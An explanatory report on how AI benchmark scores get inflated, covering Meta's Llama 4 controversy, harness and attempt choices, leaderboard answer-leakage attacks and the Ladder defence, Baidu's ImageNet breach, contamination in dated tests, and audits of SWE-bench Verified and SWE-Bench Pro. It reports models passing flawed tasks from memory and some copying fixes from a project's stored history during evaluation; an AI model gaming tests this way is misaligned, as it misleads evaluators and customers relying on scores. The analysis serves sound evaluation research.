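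Some people also accused Meta of training on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting up the models. At least one poor result came from how the test was graded. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, its index score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

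The episode returned to the news when Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun told the Financial Times the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

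Branford and Kraft treat LeCun's remark as an admission of manipulation. The remark is strong evidence that Meta chose models to suit benchmarks, which its own announcement had already revealed for Arena, but it is not evidence that Meta trained on test sets. LeCun was leaving after disagreements with the company, and he may not have known the details first-hand, because he had said that he had hardly been involved with its language models since the first Llama.

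Arena's current rules address part of what happened. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

### One model, many possible scores

A developer that sticks to one model can still choose how many attempts to give it. A model that solves a task 40% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. Both percentages are accurate, but only the first describes what a customer gets from a single try. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports Gemini scores from one attempt unless otherwise stated, and averages several trials on small benchmarks. Averaging reduces the effect of luck and avoids the inflated score that would come from picking the best trial.

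The developer also chooses the harness and the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model may work through a problem before it answers. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that the developers of SWE-agent, a coding system, improved the results of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 percentage points by changing the harness alone.

Safeguards can also affect scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of protection. TechSpot reported that Fable scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, while Mythos, which has looser safety settings, scored 60.9%. Fable is the version for general use, so its lower score is the relevant one for most customers.

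Developers choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and by chance each scores higher than the other on 10 of 20 benchmarks. Each developer can publish a table of only the 10 benchmarks on which its own model scored higher. Either developer can also add results from internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check.

#### Four launches in one week

In early September 2026, four companies released models within days of each other. Each published a score on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents:

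| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Nobody had run the four models in the same experiment, so these numbers are weak evidence that Meta had the best coding model or that Anthropic was well behind. The scores span 8 points, which is less than SWE-agent gained by changing its harness.

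Marie traced where the companies got their rivals' scores. Google said it used other developers' own figures unless it stated otherwise, and it took its DeepSWE comparisons from a public leaderboard. Meta combined scores from its own tests, leaderboards and rivals' announcements. OpenAI's table repeated whole rows of numbers from Anthropic's. Quoting a published score can be fairer than re-running a rival's model badly, but a company can spend weeks tuning the set-up for its own new model and then compare the result with an older score that a rival got at a lower effort setting.

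The same older models also had very different scores in different companies' tables:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta and Anthropic both report a higher AutomationBench score for Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than double Anthropic's. A reader who compared Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore get the opposite order. Marie attributes differences this large to some combination of benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets and scoring.

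Using one harness for every model would remove some of this freedom, but that harness might suit one company's model better than another's. Letting each company use its own may be closer to testing what customers buy, but the score then describes the whole product, not the model alone. Either way, readers need to know which set-up produced the score. One simple way to tell them is to put the set-up in the model's name. Many entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) now include the effort setting there, and a few also include the harness, as in "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)".

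## Keeping questions secret, rationing attempts and adding new ones

Developers cannot train on test items they have never seen, so many test designers keep a private test set. But each reported score depends on the hidden answers, so it reveals a little about them. With enough scores, a developer can raise its results on the test without making its model more capable.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

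On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, competitors typically receive the test questions without the answers and submit a list of answers for scoring. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions. A competitor could answer "yes" to all of them, then change the first answer to "no" and resubmit. If the score rises, the right answer is "no", and if it falls, the right answer is "yes". Repeating this for each question would reveal the whole answer key after about 500 submissions, without the competitor solving any of the questions.

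*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a quicker attack. The competitor submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each surviving list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the final list beats 50% by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*). On a test with 4,000 hidden answers, 1,000 random submissions should reach about 61%. When Blum and Hardt simulated a test of this size, the final list did no better than guessing on 8,000 further answers that did not count towards the leaderboard.

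Most of the damage comes from using earlier scores to decide what to submit next. If the competitor had fixed all 1,000 submissions in advance, a standard bound would guarantee at least a 95% chance that every score fell within 3.7 points of its true value.

Developers of language models usually can't see the questions in a private test set, so they can't submit hand-made lists of answers. They can still test a model repeatedly, keeping whatever changes raise the score. This leaks information about the answers more slowly than submitting such lists would. A score on 500 questions can take only 501 values, so it carries about 9 bits of information, while the key to 500 four-option questions contains 1,000 bits. A developer would need at least 112 scores to recover the whole key, and far more in practice, but a few extra points may be enough to overtake a rival.

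Kaggle's main defences in 2015 were to limit how often people could submit and to split the hidden answers in two. One part determined the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other determined the final ranking. The final ranking is much safer, because nobody sees those scores until the contest is over. A permanent leaderboard has no closing date, so its designer can't withhold scores this way. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, but with 4,000 answers, the random-list attack works even if reported scores are off by up to 1.6 points.

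### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a rule that tells competitors less. The organiser keeps a record of each competitor's best reported score. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the organiser reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old one. With a margin of 1 point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Reported score |
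|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 71% |

A competitor who changes one answer out of 500 moves the actual score by only 0.2 points and will nearly always get the same reply whether the change was right or wrong. The reported score can rise at most 100 times, and every reply between rises is identical, so even thousands of submissions reveal little.

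Under ordinary reporting, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder reduces this to a power of the logarithm, roughly (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and *n* test answers. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below about √(log(*k*)/*n*). The Ladder's guarantee is still weak for a small test. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 answers, the formula gives an error of about 16 percentage points, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves out.

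The rule did much better in their simulation, which used a version that sets its own margin, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Even after they adapted the random-list attack to this rule, the error was no larger than chance would produce among random lists.

Blum and Hardt also applied their Ladder rule to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, because competitors had not overfitted much. They suggest this is because people who act only on clear improvements are already following something like the Ladder. The rule may therefore make little difference, good or bad, in an honest contest.

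It has a drawback when models are close. In the table, the second submission gets no credit for being 0.7 points better than the first, even if the improvement is real. The basic version also assumes that each competitor has one account, since someone with many accounts gets separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter version in which the organiser keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard, so extra accounts bring no advantage.

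### Baidu's extra submissions

ImageNet's organisers kept the answers to its test set secret and scored submissions on their own server, with a limit of two a week. On 19 May 2015, they told competitors that one group had used several accounts to get around the limit (ImageNet, 2015).

In a second notice, dated 2 June, ImageNet (2015) named the Chinese search company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, about four times the limit for that period. The team made more than 40 of them in five days in March.

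The organisers explained that extra submissions help in two ways. A team can pick the best of many nearly identical models, for "a small but potentially significant advantage", and it can use test results to guide its research. The first advantage was probably small. On a test of 100,000 images with an error rate of 5%, the luckiest of 200 equally good models would gain about 0.2 percentage points on average, and less if the models made mostly the same mistakes. However, a gap that small can separate leading teams. The second advantage is harder to estimate, because it affects every later model that builds on the results.

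The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised on its behalf for exceeding the limit and called this a mistake. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu then dismissed Wu and declared "zero tolerance" for rule-breaking. Wu told AIwire (2015), "We didn't break any rules, and the allegation of cheating is completely baseless", although the team's apology had acknowledged the extra submissions.

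The limit failed because the organisers counted submissions by account, and accounts were easy to create. They took more than five months to discover the breach.

### Did years of reuse spoil ImageNet?

If repeated testing reveals so much about a test, the popular image benchmarks of the 2010s should have become useless, because researchers tuned their models on the same images for almost a decade. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that used CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes.

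Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for both benchmarks. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photos uploaded around the same time as the originals and paid people online to confirm what each one showed. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points and the models stayed in almost the same order, as described in the first section.

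The pattern of the losses suggests that overfitting was not the main cause. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from earlier test results, so overfitting should have made them lose more. In fact, models with higher original scores lost slightly less. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 60% on the original test would be expected to score 46.4% on the new images, and one that scored 80% would be expected to score 68.6%, so a 20-point lead grows to about 22 points. On CIFAR-10, each additional point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 additional points on the new one.

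Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of pictures, all with correct labels. In one version, workers agreed on the labels about as often as they did for the original images. The other two used pictures with higher agreement. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the first version and 2.1 points above it on the easiest, so a small change in how they selected pictures was enough to account for the whole drop.

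This is strong evidence against the worst fears about reuse, but it has limits. If overfitting had inflated every model's original score by the same number of points, the line would look much the same. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt ImageNet's validation set, whose answers were public, rather than the secret test set that Baidu had used. That arguably makes the result more impressive, because researchers had used the validation set freely. The ranking was less stable at the top. The first-place model came third on the new images, and the fourth-place model came first. Those differences could easily have been due to chance, but they would matter to a developer whose rewards depend on being first.

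Language-model benchmarks may not hold up as well. Recht and colleagues suggest that ImageNet held up partly because researchers trained similar models in similar ways on one fixed training set, which limited how much they could accidentally fit the test images. Language-model developers no longer share a training set, so scores on a new test can drop far more for one company's models than for another's, as they did on GSM1k.

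### Rewarding skills that are not on the list

Limiting attempts protects a particular set of answers but gives developers no reason to work on abilities that the test leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies that problem as a game between a test designer and a developer. In this game, any improvement on a task is real, and the harm comes from neglecting other tasks. This differs from the rank-competition game described earlier, in which test-specific effort did not improve a model's ability.

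Let *F* be the set of all tasks that matter to society, and |*F*| the number of them. Each task *f* has a weight μ(*f*) for how much it matters, and *f*(θ) is how well a model θ performs it. Society wants the developer to maximise

*u*(θ) = Σ μ(*f*) × *f*(θ).

The designer knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know others. The designer first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds a model, and the designer runs the test.

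If the designer publishes a fixed list of tasks, nothing outside the list affects the score, so the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues proved that for any incomplete list, the developer's best choice is, in some circumstances, not the best for society. Their proof uses a worst case, in which a task missing from the list matters more than everything on it. In reality, skills often improve together, so a published coding test may well reward some mathematical ability by accident.

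Now suppose the designer draws one task at random from a secret collection. The developer doesn't know which task to expect, so its best choice is to maximise

Σ π(*f*) × *f*(θ),

where π(*f*) is the probability it assigns to task *f* being drawn. It has reason to work on everything it thinks might come up.

Suppose coding, maths and translation matter equally, but the designer has tasks only for coding and maths. If the designer publishes the tasks, the developer can ignore translation. If the designer keeps them secret and the developer thinks all three skills are equally likely to be tested, the developer will work on translation too. So secrecy can lead a developer to improve a skill that the designer has never thought of, but only because the developer overestimates how much the designer knows.

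How much society loses depends on how far the developer's expectations differ from society's needs. Truong and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the gap in *u* between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. They prove that regret is at most 4*B* × TV. *B* is the largest difference in performance between any two models on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between μ(*f*) and π(*f*), ignoring their signs. If the developer expects coding with 50% probability, maths with 30% and translation with 20%, TV is 1/6 and regret is at most two-thirds of *B*. If its expectations match society's needs exactly, regret is zero.

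### How repetition wears secrecy down

A test used only once has little value as a leaderboard. In the repeated version of the game, the designer draws *k* tasks each round and reports the average score. The developer then learns which tasks were drawn. After *t* rounds, the developer has seen *kt* tasks and has a better idea of what the designer tests. In the example, the developer would notice that translation never comes up.

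Truong and colleagues assume that the developer begins with the right expectations and then combines them with what it sees. The observed tasks get a weight of *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|) in its new expectations, so TV can't be larger than that, and regret after *t* rounds is at most

4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|).

With 1,000 tasks in all and 20 revealed per round, the bound is about 0.08*B* after one round and 0.36*B* after five. But regret can never exceed *B*, since no two models differ by more than *B* on any task. The bound is therefore useful only while *kt* is less than |*F*|/3, which in this example means 16 rounds, or less than four months on a leaderboard with weekly tests. A tighter version of the same proof replaces the 4 with a 2, because the proof depends on how far two models differ on each task, which is always between −*B* and *B*. The bound would then stay useful for 49 rounds.

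These are upper limits on the damage, and the actual damage may be smaller. For example, a developer could learn the designer's tasks without doing society much harm if those tasks were a fair sample of everything that matters.

The bound also requires the developer to change its mind slowly. In the theorem as printed, the developer's starting belief has the weight of only one observed task, but the formula follows only if that belief has the weight of |*F*| observations, as in the proof of a later theorem. In the example, the developer would have to give its initial guess as much weight as 1,000 observed tasks. With the printed weight, the observed tasks would account for 20/21 of its expectations after one round, and the bound would be useless from the start. How quickly a secret test loses its effect therefore depends heavily on how readily the developer changes its mind, which would be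 hard to measure.

The designer can slow the leak by revealing fewer tasks, but this makes the scores noisier. If a model's performance varies between tasks with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of its average over *k* tasks is about σ/√*k*. The table uses σ = 20 points and |*F*| = 1,000.

| Tasks revealed per round | Standard error | Rounds for which the bound is useful |
|---|---|---|
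| 5 | 8.9 points | 66 |
| 20 | 4.5 points | 16 |
| 80 | 2.2 points | 4 |

Halving the error requires revealing four times as many tasks, which uses up the secret ones about four times as fast. Giving every model the same tasks makes comparisons less noisy. A designer who reports scores but never reveals the tasks should also do better than the table suggests, as long as the tasks don't leak in some other way.

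Truong and colleagues explored the trade-off in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They used 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate which of eight underlying skills each question required. They took a pool of 400 tasks and assumed that the designer knew only the 90 that relied on just four of the skills. When the designer published its tasks, publishing more could not make up for the missing skills. When it kept them secret, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to producing the best possible model for society.

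Over 200 rounds, the developer's model drifted away from what society wanted, and it drifted faster when the designer revealed more tasks per round. The drift reversed if the designer kept finding and filling gaps in the test, for instance by following up users' complaints. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update the test slowly, and Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks do both by default. Filling gaps takes work, though, and Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

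The simulation illustrates the theory but does not test its main assumption about how developers behave. The tasks came from real data, but the developer was software that followed the rules of the game. Real developers might react to secrecy differently, for example by reading earlier papers by a designer's staff to work out which skills the designer is likely to test.

### Tests with dated questions

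Another defence is to keep adding new questions. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes problems from the regular contests on three programming websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, and records the date of each. The first year produced 511 problems, with an average of about 17 automatic tests each. To score a model, an evaluator uses only problems that appeared after the model's training data ended. If the developer hasn't published that date, the evaluator uses the model's release date.

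The dates also point to likely contamination. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on problems published after its official cut-off date of November 2023. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones, but this is less conclusive because the later problems may have been a little harder. In an earlier and cruder check, cited by Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, GPT-4 solved all ten old CodeForces problems and none of the ten recent ones.

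A drop in scores at the cut-off date does not alone prove contamination. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. None of the models could have memorised an outcome, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period close to their cut-off date, and that knowledge gradually becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie proved that comparing scores from before and after the date can't distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

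To tell contamination from stale knowledge, an evaluator can look for a sudden change in scores exactly at the cut-off date, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, or compare the model with one that could not have seen any of the answers. Jain and colleagues had a rough version of the second comparison. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months, so the later problems can't have been vastly harder. DeepSeek's drop also appeared mainly on LeetCode and hardly at all on AtCoder. These comparisons make contamination by far the most likely explanation for DeepSeek's drop, and stale knowledge should matter less for programming puzzles than for world events.

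#### LiveBench and the work of keeping it new

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea beyond programming. It had 1,000 questions in six categories, including maths, data analysis and language. Some came from recent contests, news articles, datasets and film synopses. For one task, a program adds spelling mistakes to the abstract of a new scientific paper and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. Software can check the answer to every question, so no AI model or person has to judge the replies.

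The designers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test would be new about every six months. They hold back each new batch for a month before publishing it. To keep the work manageable, they limited the leaderboard to about 50 models, each of which must answer around 200 new questions a month. Programs generate many of the questions, which also saves labour. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, collected results for 58 models in seven categories.

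White and colleagues report that rankings before and after each of the first two updates correlated above 0.997. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because each comparison was between two mostly identical tests. The first update added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132.

At any time, about five-sixths of the questions are public. If a developer trained a model on all of them and it remembered every answer, a true score of 60% would become about 93%. Training and releasing a model takes time, so a real developer would probably train on fewer of them. The designers could also detect an advantage that large by comparing the model's scores on public and private questions. But with about 167 private questions, the standard error for a 60% model is nearly 4 points, so they could miss a modest advantage.

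#### New questions of an old kind

Even a new question may be of a familiar type. A developer that wants a high score on LiveBench's spelling task can run a similar program on a million old abstracts and train on the results. Thousands of past contest problems are available as practice for the next LiveCodeBench update. This kind of practice involves no leaked answers, and the date filter doesn't catch it. Dated questions therefore protect against contamination but not against training on the test task.

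New questions can reveal how narrow some training has been. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on the easy LiveCodeBench problems with their scores on an extended version of the older HumanEval. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench. The models with large gaps were mostly fine-tuned versions of open models. These gaps would shrink if developers also trained their models for LiveCodeBench.

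Truong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their game. Developers still learn what a collection of tasks contains when a designer draws new ones from it each month, so the designer has to change what the test covers to keep rewarding broad ability. Another way to deal with familiar question types is to give every model the same practice before the test, as Zhang and colleagues did.

A more aggressive way to try to keep a test hard is to have people write questions that the current best models get wrong, train new models on those questions and repeat. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that the models' progress can stall after a few rounds.

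### Leaks outside the leaderboard

The most basic leak comes from running the test. Most leading commercial models are available only through the developer's own service, so evaluators have to send the developer every question. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can record these questions and that they may end up in later training data. Human exams such as the SAT, the US college entrance test, face a smaller risk because test-takers can remember only a few questions and usually have little chance to spread them.

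LiveBench's newest questions are therefore secret from the public but not from the companies whose models have already answered them. The evaluator does not send the answers, which helps a little, but a company could have its staff or a stronger model work them out. This may be quite easy for maths or programming. Even without the answers, the questions show what kind of practice would help.

A contract can forbid a company from storing test questions or training on them, but outsiders would find it hard to check compliance. Evaluators can avoid this problem for models with published weights by running them on their own computers. For closed models, they can use each question only once or generate new ones for every test. Some benchmarks, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, also have separate hidden question sets for different levels of exposure.

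People can leak questions too. Contractors who write and check test items know the answers, and some may do similar work for AI developers. Someone who has written 50 questions for a secret test may write similar ones for a company's training data, even without copying any. It is hard to know how often this happens. Sometimes a developer has access by agreement, as OpenAI did to much of the maths benchmark FrontierMath.

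A question taken from an existing source can be older than its date suggests. LiveBench's first maths questions included problems from US and British school contests held between October 2023 and early 2024, months before the benchmark came out, and solutions were already online. White and colleagues reworded the problems and reordered the answers, which prevents a model from relying on simple memorisation but not from using what it has learned about how to solve the original. For one programming task, they took LeetCode problems with solutions from a public code collection, removed the last part of each solution and asked models to complete it. A model trained on that collection could have seen the missing lines.

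## Replacing a worn-out test

When developers have learned too much about a benchmark, or models score too close to its ceiling, a test designer can publish a successor. New tasks remove the advantage of having memorised the old ones, but they can have flaws of their own, and scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, has had two prominent successors, both made from the same kind of material as the original. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, has also had two successors, and the second changed the whole format.

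### How a SWE-bench task works

Each task begins with a real bug report or request that someone posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A programmer has since dealt with it. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

Software then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass and should still pass after the fix, so they show whether the patch has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

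The original tasks came from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Many were unfair because the report was too vague, the tests rejected correct fixes, or the test results depended on how the evaluator had set up the computer. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers judging each one independently. It kept 500 and published them that August as SWE-bench Verified.

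### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The models might have been reaching their limits, or the remaining tasks might have been faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

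They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that were not in the report. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One such task came from a fix for three bugs in a mathematical function. The model received the report for only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how narrow the tests could be. A user wanted Pylint's diagrams to show what type of data each part of a program expects. The programmer who made the change added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name appears nowhere in the user's report, so a model could produce the diagrams the user wanted and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

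The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. The engineers did not audit the other 362 tasks, so they could not tell how many of those had tests that were too easy to pass.

#### How a flawed task favours memory

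A model trained on the later version of Pylint may reproduce the name `get_annotation` and pass a task that a better programmer who had not seen the name would fail. OpenAI found a similar case with its own model GPT-5.2. A task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, had tests that required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that Django might have added this setting "around 4.1 or 4.2", and its solution used the setting.

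GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. The model may not have solved all 31 from memory, because a model can sometimes guess a function's name from the code around it.

Flawed tasks can even rank a model that is worse at programming above a better one. Suppose model A solves none of the 82 flawed tasks and 90% of the other 418, for a score of 75.2%. If model B solves only 85% of the other tasks but has memorized enough to pass half of the flawed ones, it scores 79.3%.

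The flaws also matter more as models improve. The table assumes that a model fails all 82 flawed tasks and that the other 418 are sound.

| Sound tasks solved | Score | Share of failures that come from flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.8% | 28% |
| 90% | 75.2% | 66% |
| 98% | 81.9% | 91% |

The flaws were a minor problem when the best models solved half of the sound tasks. Once models solve nearly all the sound tasks, a developer can raise its score much more through the flawed tasks than by making its model better at programming.

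#### What the models remembered

OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorised the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, the original fix and the tests, and let it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. All three recalled some of the material. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini was given only a task's ID and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

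An interrogating model that has the answer may reveal it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. The transcripts leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published only a few examples and no count for each model, so readers can't tell from them how many points memorization added or which developer gained most.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming. It stopped reporting them and asked other developers to do the same. The evidence supports retiring the test for models with high scores, where a difference of a few points could come from either memory or skill. It gives much less reason to doubt the earlier rise in scores, and OpenAI wrote that the benchmark had given a strong signal of progress after its release. As a competitor, OpenAI also had an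 interest in which test replaced the benchmark.

### Would anyone use the patch?

The tests can also accept patches that a project would reject. In March 2026, METR reported on an experiment in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

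People do not always agree about code, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already accepted all of these, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a programmer could easily fix. Others did not fix the bug or broke other parts of the code.

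The conditions were not quite fair to the models, which had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. However, maintainers ignored a requirement that patches include their own tests, which made the task easier for the models. METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

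Benchmark scores also rose about 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Among models that set records when they came out, the difference is only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's study found less evidence of unfair tests than OpenAI's audit did. The maintainers reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI had found flaws in more than half of the 138 tasks it audited. Sampling may explain the difference. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample included failures by weaker models, which have more ordinary reasons to fail. A patch can also be wrong even when the task's tests are unfair. Together, the studies show that the automatic tests reject some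 valid patches and accept some poor ones. For models from 2024 and 2025, accepting poor patches was probably the bigger problem.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a guide by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. OpenAI had also questioned models about these tasks and found some signs of memorisation, but far fewer than on Verified. No model could reproduce a complete fix.

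The best score on the new test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the test.

For this second audit, OpenAI first used software to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so some of those may be broken too.

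Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified. Tests checked for unstated details, and descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes through, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

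A score of 80.3%, or 587 tasks, is suspicious in itself if 30% of the tasks are broken. The AI agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Weak tests can account for some of these passes but probably not all. A model can still pass some broken tasks, and it may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it or found it during the evaluation.

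Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, because some models were copying the fix from the project's stored history. It replaced the test with DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. With the new test, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

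Replacing the tasks also didn't stop scores from depending on the harness. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Pro, the model scored 38.3% with a plain harness and 50.7% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI had reported 54.4%. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with CAIS's plain harness, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

Both successors failed partly because they took their tasks from old bug fixes. When programmers fix a bug, they discuss it at length and then write tests for the solution they chose, with no reason to make those tests fair to someone who solves the problem differently. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing models. That would cost more than collecting old bug fixes, but the tasks could be secret and fairer.

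### What developers report now

OpenAI did not name another successor, and no single coding test has taken over. The four companies that launched models in early September 2026 all reported DeepSWE scores. OpenAI's launch page for one of those models, *GPT-6 Astra*, also highlights Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench, and tests of science and computer use. The model had already reached or nearly reached the maximum score on at least three of the page's benchmarks, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench.

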